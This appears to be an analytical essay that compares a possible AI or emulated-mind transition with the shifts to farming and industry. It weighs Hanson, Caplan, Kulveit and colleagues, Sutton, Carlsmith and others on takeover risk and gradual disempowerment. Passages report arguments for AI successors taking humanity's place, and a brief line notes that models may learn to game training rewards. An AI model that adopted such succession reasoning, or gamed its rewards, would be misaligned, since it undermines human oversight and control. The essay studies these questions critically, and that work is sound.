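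Hanson's own theory also implies that values adapt only partly. He thinks people evolved to find forager behaviour natural, farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to make them act otherwise, and people drift back to forager attitudes as they get rich. If values had fully adapted to farming, people would not drift back. In an interview, Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he concedes that this account is "certainly questionable", but considers it plausible enough.

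The premise is about half right. Ideas about rank, sex and work change with the economy, so present-day disgust at an em's attitude to copying itself deserves little weight. Objections based on more stable wants deserve more. For example, a forager would have understood the objection that workers in a future society will be unable to escape a cruel employer.

### Whether people always prefer their own era

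Hanson writes that most people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood them. The people in this record were more selective. Many Ju/'hoansi feared the bush, the Mangola Hadza asked for help with a farm of their own, and John Lincoln followed a friend to Woolwich. Cotton spinners accepted the small jenny but not the factory machines.

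When people did object, it was mostly to something they stood to lose, which a general fear of change does not explain. But this is not quite a fair test of Hanson's claim, because they were judging something nearby that they could visit or hear about from relatives, while he is talking about distant futures. He reports that in his forty years among futurists, audiences have become deeply uncomfortable when he describes such a future in plausible detail. Nobody described life in 1900 to villagers in 1750 and recorded their reactions, so the historical record can't show whether he is right about that.

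### What dislike is worth as evidence

The strength of dislike as evidence depends on how often people would dislike a good future as well as a bad one:

odds that a future is bad, after noticing the dislike = odds before × (chance of disliking a bad future ÷ chance of disliking a good one)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would dislike 95% of the strange futures that are bad for their residents and 80% of the good ones. Someone who thought a strange future had a 50% chance of being bad, and then noticed that she disliked it, should raise that to about 54%. If she would dislike every strange future, she should stay at 50%. The closer the rates of dislike for bad and good futures are, the stronger Hanson's argument is.

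There have been only two past transitions on this scale, to farming and to industry. A forager who disliked the prospect of farming would have been right that it meant more work and more sick children for a very long time, at least in many places. A villager who disliked the prospect of industry in 1760 would have been roughly right about his children's lives and wrong about his great-great-grandchildren's. Two cases are too few to show that incumbents' dislike is either worthless or reliable.

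### The approval of later residents

The same formula applies to people who like the society they were born into. If 90% of residents would approve of a good society and 75% would approve of a bad one, their approval should raise our confidence that their society is good only from 50% to about 55%. Anyone who discounts our disgust at the em world because our values suit our era has to discount the ems' contentment for the same reason.

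Hanson's account of farming makes this problem worse. In his 2010 post *Fear Made Farmers*, he calls the behaviour that farming required "mostly unnatural to foragers". He thinks farming societies enforced it through gods who punished wrongdoers, the threat of ostracism and the fear of death, and that this pressure probably worked better when farmers denied feeling it. On this account, a farmer who said he was content with his lot said so partly because the pressure had worked.

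Hanson expects something similar in the em world. In *Forage vs Farm Future* he suggests that farming's tools, such as religion and self-sacrifice, could help get our descendants to accept even stranger lives, and that religious ems might more readily accept being deleted and replaced by more efficient versions of themselves. *The Age of Em* adds two more reasons to doubt what ems would say about their lives. Employers would copy people who love the work, so there would be hardly any ems who hated it. Ems would also have to suspect that any unusual experience, including a stranger asking whether they were happy, was a simulated test of their loyalty.

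The first ems would be better witnesses because they would remember ordinary human lives. They would resemble /Xashe, who was an adult both before and after his people settled. But the first scans would probably destroy the original brain, so these ems could not go back to their old lives. Investors would also have chosen them partly for their willingness to be scanned.

Hanson gives some weight to his own attachments as an incumbent. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he writes that his culture's songs and stories bring tears to his eyes, although he now sees that culture as broken. Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, he says he wants to keep successor civilisations from throwing away parts of it that he cherishes. If we discount the views of incumbents and of the successor society's residents equally, we can still use the testimony of people who lived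 under both orders, but we can't conclude that the new society will be good just because its residents will like it.

### Alexander's objections

Alexander accepts much of Hanson's reasoning. He agrees that our ancestors would have looked at our era with horror, and that if happiness is all that counts, it's hard to fault a world of happy people who work eighteen hours a day. But he asks why that should stop him defending his values, even if they are "provincial and arbitrary". Knowing where a value came from doesn't oblige anyone to give it up. He also distrusts people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will believe, because they usually picture values slightly more progressive than their own and get angry at anyone who imagines worse ones.

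His other objection is that he expects firms to alter em minds, first removing the desire for sex and then adding the equivalent of stimulants, so that nobody's attention ever wanders from the task. If employers also controlled the brain's reward centre, a worker could feel delighted by anything. Alexander thinks such ems would keep very little of what makes human lives valuable. Their approval would also be no evidence that their lives were good, since they would approve equally of terrible ones.

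Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander sees too little value in work. He notes that Alexander himself holds a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, and is the sort of person an em economy would copy. Hanson also thinks competition would preserve much of the human mind because it is useful. He argues that workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form alliances. He still considers it reasonable to worry about what we would lose.

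The first part of this answer is fair, but the second relies on what is productive happening to match what people value. In Britain the two matched poorly for a long time. Employers kept the skills they needed, while workers lost St Monday and small children lost their rest. Conditions improved later, partly through laws and partly because labour became scarce, but labour that anyone can copy would never be scarce. Alexander's more extreme scenario may not happen, but Hanson's reply gives little reason to expect that life outside work would survive.

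### Caplan's objections

Caplan objects mostly to the forecast. Hanson reminds readers that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would find this comforting if it were their own child's future. Hanson answers that he was asking readers to remember the fact rather than telling them not to worry.

The main dispute is over slavery. Caplan expects most people not to see ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and owners could use pain to make them work. He points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked under the threat of execution and built the bomb quickly. Hanson replies, in a passage Caplan quotes in an Econlib rejoinder (2016), that most people in history were not slaves, that threats of pain help only with routine physical work, and that nobody motivates the world's most productive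 people by torturing them. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first people to be destructively scanned would agree to it only if they expected decent treatment.

Caplan's argument is stronger than Hanson's. As Caplan says, the research on motivation that Hanson relies on mostly concerns workers who are free to quit, and the first volunteers' bargaining power would not pass to their millionth copies. The economist Bradley Hansen writes in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that Hanson's quick review of the history of slavery also contained errors. The freedom to leave mattered a great deal in earlier transitions. Most of the Ethiopians who won factory jobs quit within a year, and the Hadza walked home from Yaeda Chini, but an em that cannot pay for its own hardware could not leave in this way.

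Caplan also doubts that humans would survive for long. Suppose each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of taking humans' property or killing them. At a thousand times human speed, ems live through a thousand years in one calendar year. If a new generation arrives every ten years, that is 100 generations, and

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

With a new generation every thirty years, the risk is about 15% a year, which is still alarming. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but Caplan thinks it would rise as ems grew apart from humans. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the year or two his book describes.

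When Caplan asked how he valued the possible futures, Hanson gave scores from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), which Caplan published in another Econlib post:

| Future | Hanson's score |
|---|---|
| Humans never develop AI and eventually go extinct | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the em era | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

On this scale, reaching the em era adds thirty times as much value as the extinction of biological humans would remove. Caplan called that extinction the worst thing that could ever happen. Hanson replied that a loss of a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge.

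### Disliking a future and forecasting harm in it

Hanson asked critics in *My Questions For Bryan* to judge his forecasts separately from the value they placed on the scenario. Objections to his future need the same separation:

| Objection | Kind of claim | Does Hanson's argument weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ems would think nothing of deleting copies of themselves | Dislike of the residents' values | Yes, considerably |
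| Competition would strip out love and leisure | A forecast, plus a judgement that these things matter | Only the judgement |
| Owners would hurt ems that cannot quit | Forecast of harm to residents | No |
| Ems or AIs would seize our property or kill us | Forecast of harm to incumbents | No |

Hanson's argument is weakest on harm to incumbents. It asks us to see the new era as its residents do, but their view doesn't help us judge what happens to the people they replace. Hanson thinks each transition has shared its gains more widely than the last, and that many of the first farmers were foragers who switched. In Europe, however, most of the first farmers were newcomers. He also expects the em transition to reverse the trend toward wider sharing, with the descendants of a tiny fraction of humans dominating the new society.

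In a comment on Hanson's 2023 post about AI, one reader objected that he and his friends welcome new technology in general but fear superhuman AI because it could end the human race. Hanson thinks this fear is close to an ordinary fear of changed descendants. The two fears can be close in the mind of someone who has both, but they are distinct, because whether the fear of extinction is justified does not depend on how anyone feels about AI cultures.

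He is more convincing when he warns that ignorance inflames fear, since people can present a dislike as a forecast. The Luddites were right about their own pay, but the Leeds wool workers' earlier prediction of national ruin was wrong, which suggests that objectors' predictions about a whole society need the most caution. But not every gloomy forecast starts from dislike. Caplan predicted that owners would treat ems as slaves, yet he doubted that simulated people would be conscious at all, and he ended his review by hoping that the age of em would come.

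## How an AI transition would differ from farming and industry

Hanson treats AI as the next in a series of economic changes. But farming and industry shared features that AI may lack, and some of those features helped produce the gains that later generations enjoyed. If AI lacks them, industrial Britain's eventual success is weaker evidence that an AI transition would also turn out well.

### When machines can do every job

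In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and governments give people roughly what they want, at least some of the time. Part of the reason is that people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a larger part is that these systems have needed people to function. This is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without people.

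| | Why it has had to serve people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages are about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people as workers and customers | Income goes to whoever controls AI, and firms sell mostly to each other |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin a community tend to die with it | AIs write, spread and respond to ideas without people |
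| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines do the policing |

On this account, people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Firms that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People also couldn't easily use one system, such as the state, to repair another, such as the economy. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

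Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might stay rich, or become much richer, while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In a worse case they describe, AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

The argument that an AI transition would differ from earlier ones depends on AI leaving no other work for people to do. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine a system in 2030 that does a junior analyst's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. She could keep her job only by accepting about $10,000 herself. The power loom put a similar limit on handloom weavers' pay, but there was other work, at least for their children, and wages for it eventually rose. If AI can do the other work too, the limit applies to every job. It would also keep falling as computing got cheaper,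 and could fall below what a person needs to live on.

Economists usually reply that as long as there are too few computers to do everything worth doing, it pays to use them where they have the largest advantage and to hire people for the rest. This is a good reason to expect some jobs to survive, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. Copying AIs also has the same effect as population growth in a Malthusian economy, where wages fall as more workers share the same land. A farming population took generations to double, but the number of AI workers could double as fast as factories could build the chips to run them.

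### States that don't need taxpayers

Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring beginners, then lay off junior staff, and then replace managers. They worry more about what governments will do afterwards. States that live on oil or minerals have less reason to educate their citizens, because their revenue depends little on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but nobody with money would have a financial reason to pay for the school.

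Rulers have used income from natural resources very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still at 109 per thousand. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

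Drago and Laine answer that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Oman's ruler spent money on his people partly because he feared a revolt, and a state with automated surveillance and armed drones would have little to fear. They also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This finding is more encouraging than they acknowledge, since many rich countries would begin an AI transition as democracies.

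Farming societies are stronger evidence than oil states against the argument that rulers treat people well when they need their labour. Kings needed peasants' labour for thousands of years and mostly treated them badly. Soviet and Chinese officials depended on farmers for grain and still took so much that millions starved. In Britain, Parliament refused cotton weavers a minimum wage when industry needed almost 200,000 of them. At most, the need for workers has ensured that enough of them stayed alive. Their lives improved when labour was scarce, when they could leave and when they could vote. Much of the later gain in life expectancy came from vaccines and disease control, which AI could improve whether or not people had bargaining power.

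So the need for labour did less for people than the argument suggests, but it did set a minimum, and that minimum could disappear. Military history gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Drago and Laine retell an argument from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) that scarce bronze gave power to small elites who fought from chariots, while plentiful iron let rulers arm much of the population. Economic inequality fell after iron spread. AI could strengthen whoever owns the computers, as bronze strengthened the charioteers, or it could become cheap enough for everyone to have their own.

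*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progresses without interruption while people lose power. People who still have votes and jobs could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be difficult because firms would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

### Successors who are not our children

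People have lost their land to unrelated successors before. Most British workers of 1800 could expect any benefits of industry to go eventually to their own descendants, but European foragers could not expect the same of farming. Most of the first farmers in Europe were newcomers, so most of the people who later lived on the foragers' land descended from strangers. The Ache also lost their forest to outsiders.

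The strangers were still human, though. Foragers and farmers could marry, and both wanted food, rest and children who survived. Because they shared these wants, it is reasonable to count later farmers' health when judging the transition, even on land where the foragers' families had died out, but AIs may not want any of these things.

Lavazza and Vilaça hold in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) that humanity is valuable because people are sentient, conscious and rational. They argue that we should prevent human extinction, but that if a virus or climate change made it unavoidable, it might help to envision a successor that could preserve this value. In their view, whether the successor is conscious matters much more than its ancestry.

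### Whether AIs have experiences

Mill workers could clearly feel tired or happy, but AIs may feel nothing. If so, nothing would be good or bad for them, and a successor society could be rich, peaceful and full of activity without benefiting any of its AI residents.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one way this could happen. In his scenario, digital minds can buy specialised modules for tasks such as planning or arithmetic. Minds that outsource more of their work are more productive, so they spread. Eventually hardly anything remains except modules trading services with each other. If efficient modules don't need to be conscious, consciousness disappears without anyone deciding to remove it.

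Most of the evidence used to judge past transitions would not help show whether an AI transition was good for the AIs themselves. AIs learn to talk about feelings from human writing, and developers train them further on how to answer questions about themselves, so their words reveal little. Training also shapes their choices, and they have no skeletons to examine for signs of poor childhood health. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness and looked for them in AI systems. They found no strong candidates among the systems of the time, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Theorists disagree about whether this is the right test, and some think that ordinary computers can't be conscious whatever software they run.

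The doubt matters most if AIs replace people altogether. Laine, in *Alignment and succession*, separates the idea that AIs should make the decisions from the idea that they could be the only beings whose experiences matter. In the second case,

expected value of an AI-only society = chance that AIs have experiences × value if they do

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the AIs are conscious should prefer a human society unless the AI society, if conscious, would be more than 3.3 times as good. A society that includes both humans and AIs does not require this gamble. But keeping humans in charge has its own risk. As a reader of Laine's essay pointed out, if AIs can suffer, people might cause enormous suffering without realising it.

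### A change within one lifetime

Where people domesticated their own crops, the change took so long that hardly anyone saw an established livelihood replaced within their lifetime. In Britain, industrialization took about 110 years to make ordinary families clearly better off. If AIs took over most work within thirty years, a woman who is twenty-five today would have started out in the old economy, live through the whole transition and grow old in the new one.

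Drago and Laine thought in 2025 that AI able to do most jobs could arrive within a few years. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to create, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. Either way, people would have far less time to change laws, schools and habits than they had during the transitions to farming and industry.

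A fast change might also look good at first. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* use, wages rise while machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last task is automated. Wages probably rise at first because people are still needed to complete work that machines have made cheap, and fall later because too many people compete for the few tasks left. Handloom weavers' pay similarly rose for a generation because of cheap machine-made yarn, then fell. In another of the simulations, where some tasks are never automated, wages fall sharply but recover.

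Rapid economic change would be less new to individual workers than to societies. Weavers' pay fell by almost 60% between 1806 and 1820, which is as fast as most forecasts for any single occupation today. An AI transition could differ by changing every trade at once. A fast transition would also have one large advantage for people already working when it began, because they could live to enjoy benefits that British workers of 1780 never saw.

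### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Farming was also irreversible once villages had grown, but the farmers' descendants could still improve their conditions. Britons built sewers and won the vote decades after the factories opened. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people in an AI economy would lose the ability to make such improvements, permanently and everywhere at once.

This would change who gains from caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of life today is worth 1, a year in a good AI society is worth 2, and every year after a bad outcome is worth 0. Suppose also that the risk of a bad outcome is 10% if the transition starts now and 5% if people first spend twenty years making it safer.

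| Years that count | Start now | Wait twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| The next 40 | 72 | 58 |
| The next 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,882 |

Someone who has forty years left and doesn't care about later generations does better by starting the AI transition now. Waiting is better only if at least the next 180 years count. In earlier transitions, the people alive at the time often bore the harms while later generations got the gains, but here haste would favour the people already alive. If the new society were only a tenth better than today's, though, even the person with forty years left would do slightly better by waiting.

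Cautious choices can also be irreversible, including a choice to lock in today's values. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines a case for eventually handing important decisions to AIs that keep revising their values through careful reflection. It argues that an AI society that locked in something close to today's human values would probably miss out on almost all the good it could have achieved. Freezing the values of 1700 would have preserved slavery. This is a reason not to fix values permanently, but it doesn't show that AIs would revise them better than people would.

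### The case for welcoming AI successors

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority governs humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but they don't show that the result would be good. The last step is also less certain than Sutton thinks. As far as anyone knows, the farmers who spread across Europe were no more intelligent than the foragers they replaced. They did have more surviving children. Still, AIs that anyone can copy could also prevail through greater numbers.

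Sutton has a separate reason to welcome succession. He sees four great stages in the history of the universe: dust, stars, life and now designed minds, which their makers understand well enough to improve. Present AI systems don't fit this description well, since engineers train them without understanding much of how they work. In his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton urges people to embrace the step to designed minds with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In Singapore he called the expected outcome an "unalloyed good", though he acknowledged in the conversation with Patel that some outcomes could be bad.

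Sutton also thinks that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as something alien. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, because nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were human. He compared AIs to children, saying that parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but should raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone shares. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still give their children a good education. Sutton then proposed the principle that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. The settlement of the Ache did not meet this demanding condition, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that succession will happen whatever anyone wants.

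Sutton responds to fears of losing control by arguing that most people have never had much. Ordinary citizens don't decide who controls nuclear weapons, and he considers the present situation "pretty bad". His point about control is historically fair, since few of the people ruined by the early factories could vote. But Britain's long-run gains came partly because people who lacked influence got some.

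Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, goes further and asks what would make AI a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, he interviews the British cosmologist Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone from Darwinian life to a new kind of intelligence. Rees thinks humanity should step aside if the AIs are conscious, but nobody currently knows how to check whether they are.

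Laine, a strong critic of this movement, compares its reasoning to offering someone a "forestier" forest made of plastic plants. The salesman promises more of whatever people say they like about real forests, but something is lost because nobody can list everything they value. Laine objects in the same way to making complexity or a similar quantity the goal, because a random jumble is extremely complex on one standard definition and nobody would want a universe full of it.

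A reader replied that plastic was an unfair choice, and imagined a forest with giant climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing could improve on what we have. But the reader would not replace every forest with the imagined one, because variety has value, and that is also a reason not to replace every human being.

### The case for caution

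Bostrom's 2004 paper gives a reason not to leave the outcome to competition. Besides the world of unconscious modules, he imagines one of conscious beings who only work, because humour, love, play and art no longer help them compete. These survived earlier transitions partly because they helped people find partners and allies, but they may not always do so.

His remedy is global coordination, perhaps through taxes and subsidies that support valuable but unproductive activities. Without it, any group that protected its leisure would shrink relative to groups that didn't. But an authority strong enough to control the evolution of all intelligent life could also impose a bad future on everyone, and Sutton argues in his first step that no such authority is likely to exist.

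The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's accusation of prejudice seriously in his essays *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears he lived among in Alaska and was killed by one. Treadwell's gentleness was admirable, but it did not make the bears safe. Carlsmith wants people to treat AIs with the same openness, as beings that may deserve respect, without assuming that AIs will respect people in return.

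He also distinguishes having unfamiliar values from killing people or taking what is theirs. Human societies already have ways for people with very different values to live together, such as property, tolerance and law. An AI that respected these could be very strange without being a threat. A person can therefore oppose an AI takeover, as she would a violent takeover by other humans, without being prejudiced against machine minds.

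Carlsmith also argues that the usual case for caution about AI applies to humans, including the people who make that case. If small differences in values lead to terrible futures once a mind becomes powerful enough, then other people's values should frighten us almost as much as an AI's. Someone who accepts this may decide that nobody else can be trusted with the future and try to seize it first. Carlsmith thinks this desire for control can itself do great harm, and he favours sharing power.

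### What people object to in 2026

In June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned, according to the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). These figures measure how widespread the worry is but not whether it is justified, so it helps to sort the specific objections by kind, as with the Luddites' claims.

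| Objection | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A data centre will raise my bills and use our water | Forecast about themselves |
| AI will take the job I have or hoped to get | Forecast about themselves |
| AIs could take over within a few years | Forecast about themselves and their descendants |
| People will get worse at thinking and at relationships | Mostly a forecast about descendants |
| Humans should make the important decisions, even if AIs would make them better | Value judgement |

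The data-centre objections are the most concrete. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, nearly all of which went against the industry. Opponents mentioned electricity bills, water and air pollution. The measures were on the ballot where people already cared about the issue, so the results don't represent opinion across the country. Someone can also vote against a nearby data centre and still want AI.

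Evidence about jobs is strongest for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no clear fall in the total number of jobs. Drago and Laine predicted this pattern, and it resembles what happened to the English bootmakers, who mostly kept their places while young men stopped entering the trade. But Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so part of the decline probably has other causes.

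Some of the people warning of an AI takeover helped to build the technology. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, sees a high risk of a takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most people they contacted did not answer, and those who did disagreed widely. Unlike the weavers, these researchers are forecasting an event that has never happened, so they can't check their estimates against experience.

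The forecast about thinking and relationships is common. In the Pew survey, half of respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better at it. Few of today's adults could test this on themselves, because they learned to make friends before AI companions existed. Their grandchildren could, but might value friendship differently. If the grandchildren spent most evenings with AI companions and said they were content, today's adults could call that a loss and the grandchildren could call it an improvement, even if both agreed about what had happened.
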